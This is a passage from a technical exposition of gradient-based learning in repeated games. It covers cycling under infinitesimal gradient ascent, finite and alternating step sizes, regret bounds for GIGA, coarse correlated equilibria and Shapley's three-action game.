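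Economists had already found similar problems with learning rules. Crawford (1974), in *Learning the Optimal Strategy in a Zero-Sum Game*, studied players who don't know the payoff matrix but can record what happens in each round. The paper found that for almost all two-person zero-sum games with mixed solutions, every member of a wide class of plausible learning rules is locally unstable. According to Echenique and Edlin, Crawford's work covers mixed equilibria in all finite games under a class of gradient dynamics. Dahl, in *The Lagging Anchor Algorithm*, compares the oscillation of simple gradient search to this "Crawford puzzle". IGA in a cyclic game is a borderline case, because a small displacement from the centre neither grows nor dies away, so play that starts close to the equilibrium stays close but never reaches it.

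Mixed equilibria can still be stable under some kinds of learning. Echenique and Edlin point out that Crawford's result depends crucially on the players' indifference between the actions they mix. If the row player instead receives a small private bonus or penalty for showing heads, drawn afresh each round, it has a strict preference in almost every round. The player can then play heads half the time without tossing a coin, provided the bonus is positive half the time. Its probability of heads now rises smoothly with β, where before it jumped from 0 to 1 at β = ½, so a learner has a definite probability to aim for even near the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps proved that this change, which game theorists call purification, makes mixed equilibria stable in some of the games that Crawford studied.

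### The averages over a full turn

The row player's gradient is zero at the centre, so its payoff has no term in x alone when one measures from there. Likewise, the column player's payoff has no term in y alone:

V_r = V_r(α*, β*) + uxy + my

V_c = V_c(α*, β*) + u'xy + nx

Here m = uα* + r21 − r22 and n = u'β* + c12 − c22. Over one full turn, x follows a cosine and y a sine, so both average zero. Their product also averages zero, because the product of a sine and a cosine of the same angle is half the sine of twice that angle, which completes two full waves per turn. The average strategies are therefore α* and β*, and the average payoffs equal those at the centre. Because the centre is a Nash equilibrium, this proves the theorem of Singh and colleagues for every path that never reaches the edges.

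The average of xy is zero because the two players' displacements, x and y, are a quarter-cycle out of phase. For every moment when x and y have the same sign, there is another when they have the same sizes but opposite signs from each other, so the two products cancel.

One can also find the total for an incomplete turn, without any trigonometry. Since y is (dx/dt)/u, the integral of uxy is the change in x²/2, and the integral of my is m/u times the change in x. By time T the row player has therefore earned

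[x(T)² − x(0)²]/2 + (m/u)[x(T) − x(0)]

more than it would have earned at the equilibrium. This amount stays within fixed limits however long the game lasts, so the average payoff approaches the equilibrium payoff at least as fast as a constant divided by T.

In matching pennies, m is zero. If the players start at (0.5, 0.8), the row player's total winnings are x²/2. They rise to 0.045 in the first quarter-turn, return to zero in the second, and repeat this in the third and fourth, so the row player is never behind. If the players start instead at (0.8, 0.5), on the same circle, the row player is never ahead.

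### Paths that reach an edge

Some ellipses extend outside the square. Suppose β has fallen to 0 and the column player would still like to lower it. The projection holds β at 0 while α keeps moving at a constant speed. The direction of circulation takes α towards α*, so |u'|x² falls while |u|y² stays the same, and H decreases. When α reaches α*, the column player's gradient is zero, and immediately afterwards it points back into the square. The path therefore leaves the edge at the point where the edge is tangent to an ellipse.

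The other three sides work the same way, so H can fall but never rise. If the ellipse that touches the side fits inside the square, the path follows it from then on. Otherwise, the path runs into another side and H falls again. A path that starts outside the largest ellipse that fits eventually hits a side that this ellipse touches, and then stays on the ellipse. This takes a finite time, so it doesn't affect the long-run averages.

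For an example, let someone pay the row player two extra pennies whenever both coins show heads:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Now u = 6 and u' = −4. The centre is (1/2, 1/3), so the extra payment to the row player changes only the *column* player's equilibrium strategy. The strategies follow dx/dt = 6y and dy/dt = −4x, with H = 4x² + 6y² and a period of 2π/√24 ≈ 1.28. Each side of the square touches one ellipse:

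| Side | Distance from the centre | H of the ellipse it touches |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| β = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| β = 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

The largest ellipse that fits has the smallest of these values, 2/3. On it, α varies between about 0.09 and 0.91, and β varies between 0 and 2/3.

Suppose the players start at (1, 1/3), where H = 1. The row player is indifferent, but the column player faces an opponent who always plays heads, and so moves towards tails. The path follows the ellipse H = 1 until β reaches 0, at t ≈ 0.20. At that point 6y² = 2/3, which leaves 4x² = 1/3, so x ≈ 0.29 and α ≈ 0.79. The path then slides along the bottom edge, with α falling at a rate of 2, and leaves the edge at α = 1/2, when t ≈ 0.34. By then H has fallen to 2/3, and the path stays on the limiting ellipse H = 2/3 for ever.

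Different starting points can lead to the same path. At (1, 1), where both players always show heads, the row player has no reason to change, but the column player gains by showing heads less often. The path moves down the right-hand edge, reaches (1, 1/3) after a third of a unit of time, and then continues as before. The limiting ellipse covers about 43% of the square. Paths that start inside it stay on their own smaller ellipses, and paths that start in the other 57% of the square all end up on the limiting ellipse. In ordinary matching pennies, the largest circle that fits in the square covers 79% of it.

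Every starting point gives the same long-run average payoffs, 1/3 of a penny for the row player and 0 for the column player. The row player averages 1/3 because they receive an extra 2 pennies when both players show heads, which at the centre has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

### Cycles when the players' interests are not strictly opposed

With the extra payment, this game is no longer zero-sum. Cycling requires only that u and u' have opposite signs and that the centre lies inside the square. One eighth of games with randomly drawn payoffs are cyclic, but the probability of drawing an exactly zero-sum game is zero.

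*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) considers a more general setting and calls a game Hamiltonian if swapping the rows and columns of its matrix of effects reverses the sign of every entry. For IGA, this means u' = −u. Some Hamiltonian games are not zero-sum, and some zero-sum games with curved payoffs are not Hamiltonian. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a suitable positive number makes any cyclic two-action game Hamiltonian without moving its centre. Cyclic two-action games are also harmonic, which means that, with suitable weights, the gains from all one-player deviations sum to zero at every outcome.

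A good example is the game that Bowling, in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning*, calls the "tricky game":

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row: B** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Here u = −2, u' = 2 and the centre is (1/2, 1/2), so the strategies move in circles with a period of π. Each player earns 1.5 at the centre and therefore averages 1.5 over each full circle. Bowling's thesis gives the row player's equilibrium payoff as 2, but the matrices give 1.5. On the largest circle, each player's expected payoff varies between about 0.4 and 2.6.

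Both players would prefer the outcome in which the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B, which gives them 3 and 2 respectively. But the column player can then get 3 by switching to A, which leaves the row player with 0. The row player does better by switching to B, the column player then switches back to B, and the row player switches back to A, which returns them to the first outcome.

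These payoffs are the sum of two parts. The first is matching pennies played for half a penny, where the column player tries to match and the row player tries not to. The second is a bonus that depends only on the other player's action. The row player gets 2.5 if the column player chooses B and 0.5 otherwise, and the column player gets 2.5 if the row player chooses A and 0.5 otherwise. As in the Stag Hunt, these bonuses don't appear in either gradient, so gradient ascent depends only on the matching pennies part, even though each player could give the other two extra units by choosing the right action and would lose at most one unit by doing so.

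Singh and colleagues write that IGA players earn on average what they would earn with arbitrarily complex strategies. This is true only if the complex strategies lead to the same equilibrium payoffs. In the tricky game, the players could agree that the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B, and that both will play the mixed equilibrium forever if either breaks the agreement. The row player would gain nothing by breaking it. The column player could gain 1 in one round but would lose 0.5 in every later round, so a patient column player would keep to it. Under this agreement, both players would earn more than they do under IGA.

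### How much the averages are worth

Bowling calls the convergence of average payoffs "rather weak". The strategies and expected payoffs may never settle, and a player may be doing very badly at any given moment, as long as good periods at other times make up for the bad ones. Bowling later ranked four kinds of convergence from weakest to strongest: average payoffs, frequencies of actions, expected payoffs, and strategies.

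Losing periods can last many rounds. One full cycle in matching pennies takes 1.57 units of time, or about 1,571 rounds at a step size of 0.001. On the largest circle that fits in the square, the row player loses about 125 pennies during each losing quarter-turn, which lasts about 393 rounds. Making the steps ten times smaller makes both the number of rounds and the loss ten times larger. IGA is the limit of ever smaller steps, so a correct average payoff over time may not help a player who can afford only a limited run of losses.

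Bowling also describes a problem for games with several states, such as positions on a board. Learners in these games often estimate a state's value from the rewards that follow it, and this information takes time to reach the earlier decision that led to the reward. If the values keep cycling, the state's value may already have fallen by the time the information arrives, and the learner may never credit the right decision.

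In a cyclic two-action game, however, each turn around the cycle includes both good and bad periods for a player, and the formula for the total payoff limits how far behind the player can fall. In continuous matching pennies, that limit is 1/8 on any circle inside the square. Average regret also goes to zero for both players in every cyclic game, as it does for the row player in matching pennies, because over a full turn either fixed action would have earned a player the same as following its gradient.

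IGA also has a regret guarantee against opponents who don't use it. Bowling reports that Martin Zinkevich's generalization of IGA, which is identical to IGA in two-player, two-action games, has no average regret in the long run whatever the opponent does.

The averages are most useful to someone running the process to find an equilibrium, because the average over one complete turn gives it exactly. Flokas and colleagues show that time averages can also recover the equilibrium in some of their games with indirect control. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows that average strategies and payoffs can converge to their exact equilibrium values even when fixed-size steps make the strategies spiral outward.

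## What happens when the steps are not infinitely small

Real learners update in discrete rounds, and with a fixed step size η, the closed orbits of a cyclic game become outward spirals. How far play drifts depends on choices such as whether the steps shrink over time and whether the players update simultaneously or take turns, which make no difference in the continuous limit.

Outside cyclic games, small finite steps change little. A player with a dominant action reaches the edge of the square after finitely many rounds and stays there. In a coordination game with u and u' positive, each round multiplies G by 1 + η√(uu') while play is inside the square, so G keeps its sign and grows, as it does with infinitesimal steps. Large steps can keep play from reaching an equilibrium. In the earlier common-interest game, where both players get 1 for matching, a step size of 2 and a start at (0.9,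 0.1) make each player overshoot, so play alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever.

### The outward spiral

In a cyclic game with simultaneous steps, the distances from the centre follow

x_{k+1} = x_k + ηuy_k, y_{k+1} = y_k + ηu'x_k

as long as play stays inside the square. Substituting these into H, the quantity that IGA conserves, makes the terms in xy cancel as they did in continuous time. But the squares of the steps remain, and they add up to

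H_{k+1} = (1 + η²|uu'|)H_k

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain geometrically why finite steps move away from the equilibrium. The continuous path follows a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent, so it ends outside the circle. In matching pennies with step size η, a pair of strategies at distance r from the equilibrium moves 4ηr at right angles to the radius, so by Pythagoras its new distance is r√(1 + 16η²).

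| Step size in matching pennies | Rounds per turn | Growth in distance per turn | Rounds until the distance doubles | Turns until it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 240% | 9 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 157 | 13% | 867 | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,571 | 1.3% | 86,644 | 55 |

If the steps are ten times smaller, each turn around the equilibrium takes ten times as many rounds, and the players' distance from the equilibrium takes a hundred times as many rounds to double, or ten times as many turns. Small enough steps therefore follow IGA as closely as one likes over any fixed stretch of continuous time, but no fixed step size keeps the players close to it over an unlimited number of rounds. The players who start at (0.5, 0.8) with η = 0.01 reach the edge of the square after about 640 rounds, or four turns.

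IGA preserves the area of a patch of starting points, but finite steps multiply that area by the same factor, 1 + η²|uu'|, each round. Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with a cat-shaped patch. With their settings, its area grows by 4% a round, so after 24 rounds it is about two and a half times its original size.

How play behaves at the edge of the square depends on the projection. Singh and colleagues use a rule that discards any part of a step beyond the edge. Sliding along an edge lowers H, as it does under IGA, and steps inside the square raise it again. In matching pennies with η = 0.01, play settles into a loop close to the largest circle that fits in the square, and never goes more than about 4% beyond that circle's radius.

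The loop looks harmless, but it can bias the averages. Squaring the row player's update and adding up over T rounds gives

Σ ux_k y_k = (x_T² − x_0²)/(2η) − (η/2) Σ u²y_k²

The left side is the part of the row player's payoff that depends on both displacements. In continuous time only the first term on the right exists, and it stays bounded. The second term grows with every round. In the earlier game, where the row player receives two extra pennies when both coins show heads, the long-run loop touches only the bottom edge, so the row player's steps are never cut short and y averages zero. The row player therefore earns less than its equilibrium payoff of 1/3 by η/2 times the average of u²y². With η = 0.01 this shortfall is about 0.01 of a penny per round, and it persists however long the game lasts.

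### Shrinking the steps

The obvious remedy is a step size η_k that decreases with the round number k. H is then multiplied by the product of the factors 1 + η_k²|uu'|, which stays bounded exactly when the squares of the steps have a finite sum. The steps themselves must have an infinite sum, or the players will stop making progress too early. Steps of 1/k², for example, add up to only 1.64 units of time, slightly more than one turn in matching pennies.

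Steps proportional to k^(−2/3) meet both conditions. Their squares are proportional to k^(−4/3), which sums to about 3.6 over all rounds. With η_k = 0.1k^(−2/3) in matching pennies, the distance from the equilibrium grows by at most 32% over infinitely many rounds. With η_k = 0.1/√k, the squares are proportional to 1/k, whose sum is infinite. The distance doubles after about 3,700 rounds and would grow without bound if the square had no edges.

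The edges of the square keep play bounded under the second schedule. As the steps shrink, the growth per turn tends to zero, so play gets ever closer to the largest ellipse in the square and the average payoffs still converge. With 1/√k, however, play is no longer guaranteed to stay near the ellipse on which it started.

Theorem 8 of Singh and colleagues extends both halves of their IGA theorem to decreasing step sizes. They write that several schedules will work, such as k^(−2/3), but they only sketch the proof and defer the rest to a full version. They argue that the earlier proofs for the cases in which IGA converges carry over, because those proofs used only the direction of the gradient in each quadrant. For cyclic games, they argue that play can't get trapped anywhere and that the motion approaches IGA as the steps shrink.

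The second argument needs a further condition, because the motion can approach IGA while the averages fail to converge. In matching pennies with a step of 1/k in round k, the steps have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, so play approaches a circle and keeps moving around it forever. The angle covered grows like 4 ln k, so k increases by a factor of about 4.8 with each lap. Each lap takes nearly four times as many rounds as all the previous laps together, so the average over rounds mostly reflects the current lap. On the largest circle, the row player's average payoff keeps swinging between about 0.06 and −0.06. Weighting each round by its step size would make the averages converge, because it recovers the average over continuous time.

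With step sizes proportional to k^(−2/3), the latest turn takes up a shrinking share of the rounds, so the plain average does converge, but slowly. With η_k = 0.1k^(−2/3), a million rounds of matching pennies contain only about 19 turns, and the last one takes up about 16% of the rounds.

### Keeping the overshoot

A player can also handle the edge by keeping a running total of its starting position and all its gradient steps, and letting this total leave the interval from 0 to 1. The player projects the total onto this interval only to choose its strategy. It plays its first action with probability 0.7 if the total is 0.7, always if the total is 3, and never if the total is −5.

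While the running totals stay inside the square, this rule is the same as projecting every round. The two rules differ once a total passes an edge. If a player has a total of −5 and its gradient turns positive, its strategy doesn't change until the total has risen back to 0, whereas a player that projects every round starts to move immediately. The running totals therefore lose no energy at the edges and keep spiralling outward.

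*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* analyzes this second rule in zero-sum games with two actions per player and a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. Unless play starts at the equilibrium, both players mix in only finitely many rounds, and after that at least one of them always plays a pure strategy. Yet each player's regret after T rounds is at most of order √T for every fixed step size, so the average regret goes to zero and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. The best known earlier bound for a fixed step in these games was of order T, which holds even for a player that never learns.

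In one of the paper's examples, the game is matching pennies, both totals start at 1, and the step is ½ in the units of the formulas above. Each total moves up or down by exactly 1 every round, and both players always play pure strategies. The row player wins one round, loses two, wins three, loses four, and so on. Each run of wins or losses is one round longer than the last, so n runs take n(n + 1)/2 rounds. Whenever n is a multiple of four, the row player's regret is exactly n/2. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, it is 50 pennies, an average of about 0.01 per round. The regret grows like √(T/2), so the √T bound can't be improved for this rule in general.

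The proof for other starting points and step sizes is similar. It uses an energy that, like H, is quadratic in a player's total between 0 and 1, but is linear outside that range. Finite steps add energy only while a total is crossing between 0 and 1, which takes a bounded number of rounds, so each turn of the spiral raises the energy by a roughly constant amount. The totals move at a bounded speed, so the time for a turn is proportional to the energy. After n turns, the energy is therefore of order n and the elapsed time is of order n², so the number of turns by time T is of order √T.

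By a standard inequality, a player's regret is at most a constant plus the total it would have gained by playing, in each round, the strategy it used in the next. In most rounds the strategy doesn't change, so this gain is zero. The strategy changes only during the crossings, which add at most a constant per turn of the spiral. As the players spiral away from equilibrium, the turns get longer and the strategies change less often, which limits the players' regret.

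The paper adds that its proofs also hold when the players use different step sizes. This covers the strategies in every cyclic two-action game, because a difference between |u| and |u'| has the same effect on play as a difference in step size. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) extends the √T bound to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions. The extension requires both players to start from the same strategy, outside a negligible set of such starts, and the fixed step to be sufficiently *large*.

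### Taking turns

Suppose now that the row player moves first and the column player reacts to the row player's new strategy:

x_{k+1} = x_k + ηuy_k, y_{k+1} = y_k + ηu'x_{k+1}

Changing only the last subscript removes the spiral. The first half of the round shifts each point horizontally by an amount that depends only on its vertical position, and the second half shifts it vertically by an amount that depends only on its horizontal position. Neither shift changes the area of a patch of points, so the whole round preserves area too.

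Alternating play also conserves a slightly altered version of H:

H + ηu|u'|xy

In matching pennies, this means x² + y² + 4ηxy stays constant, so the strategies lie on an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees. With η = 0.01 and a start at (0.5, 0.8), the distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.297 and 0.303 forever. With simultaneous steps, the distance would double after 867 rounds if the strategies could leave the square.

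The curve is a closed ellipse only if η√|uu'| is below 2, which in matching pennies means η < ½. Bailey and colleagues prove a corresponding result for zero-sum games whose strategies are unbounded vectors of any dimension: from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. They state the condition as "at most 2", but at exactly 2 the ellipse opens into a pair of parallel lines, and play can move further out every round. Their choice of alternating updates comes from physics. Simultaneous updates correspond to the crudest way of simulating a moving body, and alternating updates correspond to leapfrog integration, one of a family of methods that physicists use for planetary orbits because they nearly conserve energy.

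Bailey and colleagues also prove that a player who updates in turn has bounded regret whatever the opponent does. The strength of this result depends on how they define regret, which counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once against the player's strategy before the update and once against the player's strategy after it. For the row player in a cyclic game, measured from the centre, the sum of uy_k(x_k + x_{k+1}) is exactly (x_T² − x_0²)/η, with no additional term that grows. But half of these payoffs come from a strategy chosen after seeing the opponent's, an advantage that a player moving simultaneously doesn't have.

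Their theorems leave out the edges of the strategy space. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent–Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes them, using projection every round in zero-sum games with any finite number of actions. It measures the *duality gap* of the average strategies, which is the gap between Brown's upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and is zero only at an equilibrium. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and the fixed step is small enough, the gap after T rounds is at most a constant divided by T.

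The step is "small enough" if it is at most the smallest probability in that equilibrium divided by a measure of the size of the payoffs. For matching pennies, the step can be up to 1/8 in the units used above, and at 1/8 the gap is at most 44/T. A player who doesn't know the equilibrium can't check this condition in advance, so the paper also gives a rule that adapts the step during play and keeps the same rate.

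The proof tracks the altered energy, which falls when play hits the boundary. The error that projection adds to the averages in each round is at most the energy lost in that round, so the total error is bounded because the energy is bounded. In the paper's simulation of rock-paper-scissors, play touches the boundary at first, while the energy falls, then settles into a cycle that no longer touches it. When no equilibrium uses every action, the energy can rise in some rounds and this argument fails. In that case, the paper proves the 1/T rate only for starts near an equilibrium.

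Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*. Their theorem covers every finite zero-sum game and every starting point, and they checked the proof by computer in Lean. The permitted step now depends on the payoffs and on a constant δ, defined using an equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse than the used ones. This constant is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest probability of any used action, and the smallest loss from an unused action relative to the size of the payoffs. The steps must therefore be small when a used action has low probability or an unused action is almost as good as the used ones, and smaller steps make the bound of 15/(2ηT) larger. The paper also gives a two-action game in which the strategies themselves stay away from equilibrium for every step size, as the conserved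 ellipse suggests.

Simultaneous updates don't achieve this. Their standard guarantee is a gap of order 1/√T, and reaching it with projection every round requires steps that shrink or depend on a known T. To reach a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.01, a method with a 1/T rate needs ten times as many rounds, and one with a 1/√T rate needs a hundred times as many. The earlier paper by Nan and colleagues compared the two rules on random games ranging from 10 × 20 to 60 × 120 actions, using a fixed step of 0.01 for a million rounds. The gap fell like 1/T under alternating updates, while simultaneous updates did not converge. Computer searches for the worst possible game, using the best fixed step for each horizon up to 50 rounds, suggested the same two rates.

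Taking turns helps only if the step size is limited. As the step size tends to infinity, gradient ascent with running totals becomes fictitious play. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) shows that when players take turns in fictitious play on matching pennies, regret is at least of order √T from nearly all starting points, which is no better than when they move simultaneously.

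### When players see only sampled payoffs

All these theorems assume that each player learns its exact expected payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy. A player who sees only the opponent's action can still estimate this payoff correctly on average, but the errors in the estimates also push play outward.

In matching pennies, the estimated gradient is always 2 or −2, whatever the strategies are, so with simultaneous updates each round moves both α and β by exactly 2η. On average the step still points along the tangent, so the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by an expected 8η² per round everywhere inside the square. With η = 0.01, the expected growth is 0.0008 per round, compared with 0.000144 for exact gradients at a distance of 0.3. Exact gradients would keep players who start at the equilibrium there forever, but with estimated gradients they take on average about 310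 rounds to get as far from it as the nearest edge.

Alternating updates remove the tangent effect but not the random errors, so at a distance of 0.3 from the equilibrium they reduce the expected growth by less than a fifth. Shrinking the steps works better, because the expected squared distance gained over the whole game is 8 times the sum of the squared steps. Keeping that sum finite therefore bounds the effect of sampling as well as the spiral. With η_k = 0.01k^(−2/3), players who start at the equilibrium typically end up about 0.05 away from it.

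Learning is harder still for a player who sees only its own payoff, since it never finds out what its other action would have earned. It can estimate its gradient by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, and flipping the sign if it took the second action. This estimate is also right on average, but it varies widely when one action has a low probability. A row player who shows heads with probability 0.99 shows tails about once in a hundred rounds, and its estimate is then 100 or −100. If its probability of heads reaches 1, it never tries tails again and can't discover that tails has become better, so it has to keep a minimum probability on each action.

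## Games with more than two actions

With three or more actions, a mixed strategy can't be described by a single number, so gradient ascent needs a rule for updating a whole list of probabilities. Zinkevich (2003) introduced one, called generalized infinitesimal gradient ascent (GIGA), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. The paper covers a more general problem than games, in which a learner picks a point from a fixed convex set in each round and only then finds out the loss from that choice. For example, a factory may have to decide what to produce before it knows what the goods are worth.

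In a game, the set is the *probability simplex*, which contains every list of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For three actions it is a triangle with the pure strategies at its corners. Let s_t be the player's strategy in round t, and let v_t be the payoff vector, which lists what each action would have earned in that round. GIGA takes a step along the payoff vector and then projects the result back onto the simplex:

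s_{t+1} = P(s_t + η_t v_t)

The projection P subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets any negative result to zero. The amount is whatever makes the entries sum to 1. For example, if a player's strategy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the payoffs are 1, 0 and −1, and the step size is 0.3, the step leads to (0.8, 0.4, −0.2), and the nearest valid strategy is (0.7, 0.3, 0). With two actions, a projected step changes α by half the step size times the difference between the two payoffs, so GIGA follows the same paths as IGA at half the speed.

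### Why regret grows no faster than √T

Compare the player with someone who uses a fixed strategy s* throughout. In round t, s* earns v_t·(s* − s_t) more than the player does. Before projection, the step changes the squared distance to s* to

|s_t + η_t v_t − s*|² = |s_t − s*|² − 2η_t v_t·(s* − s_t) + η_t²|v_t|²

Projection onto a convex set never takes a point further from any member of the set, so |s_{t+1} − s*|² is at most this large. Rearranging gives

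v_t·(s* − s_t) ≤ (|s_t − s*|² − |s_{t+1} − s*|²)/(2η_t) + η_t|v_t|²/2

If s* would have earned much more than the player in some round, the player's strategy must therefore have moved closer to s*, apart from an error that depends on the step size. It can't keep moving closer forever, which limits the regret.

Now let η_t = 1/√t and add up the inequality over T rounds. The squared distance between two points of the simplex is at most 2, so the first terms add up to at most √T. If no payoff exceeds r_max in size, |v_t|² is at most n·r_max², and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T − 1. The total is the bound that Bowling quotes from Zinkevich:

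R(T) ≤ √T + n·r_max²(√T − ½)

In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the bound is 4√T − 1.5, so after a million rounds the average regret per round is at most 0.004. The proof makes no assumption about where the payoff vectors come from, so the bound holds even against an opponent who knows the rule and tries to exploit it. The proof requires steps that shrink over time or a step size chosen for a given T, because with a fixed step the error terms grow in proportion to T. In some two-action games, regret grows more slowly than this worst case, as the √T results for fixed steps showed.

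### Zero-sum games: the averages still converge

In a zero-sum game of any size, two players with vanishing average regret have average strategies that approach equilibrium. Let s̄ and w̄ be the average strategies of the row and column players over T rounds, and let A be the row player's average payoff. Because V_r is linear in the column player's strategy, a fixed strategy s would have earned the row player V_r(s, w̄) on average. The definition of regret then gives

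max_s V_r(s, w̄) − A = (row player's regret)/T

The column player's average payoff is −A, and the same reasoning gives

A − min_w V_r(s̄, w) = (column player's regret)/T

Adding the two equations removes A:

max_s V_r(s, w̄) − min_w V_r(s̄, w) = (sum of the two regrets)/T

The left side is the duality gap of the average strategies, which is zero only at an equilibrium. If the right side tends to zero, the averages approach the set of equilibria. They may still not converge to a single equilibrium, as Moon showed for fictitious play. A differs from each of the two bounds on the value of the game by one player's average regret. Neither average regret stays above zero in the long run, and their sum is never negative, so both tend to zero and A converges to the value. In rock-paper-scissors, two GIGA players are guaranteed a gap below 0.01 after about 640,000 rounds.

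The average-payoff part of Singh and colleagues' theorem therefore extends to every zero-sum game. The argument fails for general-sum games because adding the equations no longer cancels the two players' average payoffs.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

Vanishing regret still implies something in a general-sum game, but it concerns the joint record of play. Let π(i, j) be the average over all rounds of the probability that the row player chooses action i and the column player chooses action j. The row player has no regret if, for every action k,

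Σ π(i, j) r_ij ≥ Σ π(i, j) r_kj

where both sums run over all pairs (i, j). A distribution π that satisfies this condition, together with the matching one for the column player, is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. One can picture a mediator who draws a pair of actions from π and tells each player its part. Each player has to decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator or commit to a fixed action, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium neither gains by committing.

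A coarse correlated equilibrium π is a Nash equilibrium when the two players' actions are independent under π. Learners who react to each other usually produce a record in which their actions are correlated, and such a record can be far from any Nash equilibrium. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, each of which is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

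Players can have no regret even if they make an avoidable mistake in every round. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each earns 1 if they choose the same side. Each also decides whether to accept a bonus of 0.1, so refusing it always earns 0.1 less, whichever sides they choose. If both players always refuse the bonus and switch sides together, spending half the rounds on each side, each earns 1 per round. The best fixed action, accepting the bonus and staying on one side, would have earned only 0.6 per round, so neither player has any regret.

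### Shapley's game

The gap between no regret and equilibrium appears in actual learning in a game that Shapley published in 1964 as a counterexample for fictitious play:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's action. The column player wants to play action 3 against action 1, action 1 against action 2, and action 2 against action 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3.

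Suppose play starts at (1, 1), where the row player earns 1. The column player does better by moving to 3, the row player then follows to 3, the column player moves on to 2, and so on:

(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1) → (1, 1)

Exactly one player earns 1 at each of these six outcomes, and the cycle never visits the three outcomes where both earn nothing. Shapley remarked that fictitious play can fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. Here the players compete over who earns the 1, but both gain by avoiding the three outcomes where neither does.

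Under fictitious play, the players repeat each outcome for a run of rounds before one of them switches. Shapley proved that these runs grow exponentially. Each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the last, and the average frequencies of the actions never settle. At the end of a run of (1, 1), for example, the row player has used its three actions in about 41%, 41% and 19% of all rounds. Each player's average payoff keeps swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. Shapley's proof covers a whole class of games with the same order of preferences, so the failure to converge doesn't depend on the exact payoffs or on how players break ties.

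### Gradient learners in Shapley's game

Gradient ascent leaves the equilibrium of Shapley's game even when the steps are infinitely small. Let x and y again measure the players' distances from the equilibrium, now as lists of three numbers that add up to zero. The row player's payoff vector is the column player's strategy, so inside the triangles

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = (x₂, x₃, x₁)

In Shapley's game, moving each entry of x one place along rotates the triangle by 120 degrees. Suppose y starts as x rotated by 60 degrees in the same direction. Each player's velocity is then at 60 degrees to that player's displacement from the equilibrium. The outward component of each velocity is half the speed, so both distances from the equilibrium grow like e^(t/2) as the strategies rotate, or about 38-fold per turn, until the strategies reach the edges of the triangles. In matching pennies, the velocity has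 no outward component. Some starting points in Shapley's game lead inward, but they fill only a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs, so a random start misses it with probability 1.

Solving the equations along the edges gives a closed cycle. The table shows the first third of it, and each later third repeats the movements of the one before, with action 3 in place of 1, 2 in place of 3, and 1 in place of 2.

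| Time | Row player's strategy | Column player's strategy | Payoffs (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1.11 | (0.71, 0, 0.29) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.29, 0.71 |
| 1.52 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2.64 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.29, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.29 |
| 3.05 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50, 0.50 |

One full cycle takes 9.15 units of time, or about 9,150 rounds at a step size of 0.001. Nearby paths join the cycle in finite time because the projection removes small differences whenever a strategy reaches a corner.

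Over a lap, each player uses its three actions equally often, so the average strategies are the equilibrium strategies. But each player's expected payoff varies between about 0.24 and 0.74 and averages 0.496, nearly 50% more than the 1/3 it would get at the equilibrium. The average payoffs converge, but not to the payoffs of any Nash equilibrium, so the theorem of Singh and colleagues does not hold for games with three actions per player.

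Any fixed action would have earned 1/3 against this opponent, so each player's average regret is about −0.16. Bowling found the same pattern in simulations of a million rounds, in which the players estimated their payoff vectors from the rewards they received. Neither GIGA nor GIGA-WoLF, a variant that adjusts how fast it learns, converged in Shapley's game, and under both rules each player's average reward exceeded the equilibrium value. The strategies also failed to converge in a three-player version of matching pennies, where every player had negative regret. Each player has only two actions in that game, so the theorem can fail with a third player as well as with more actions.

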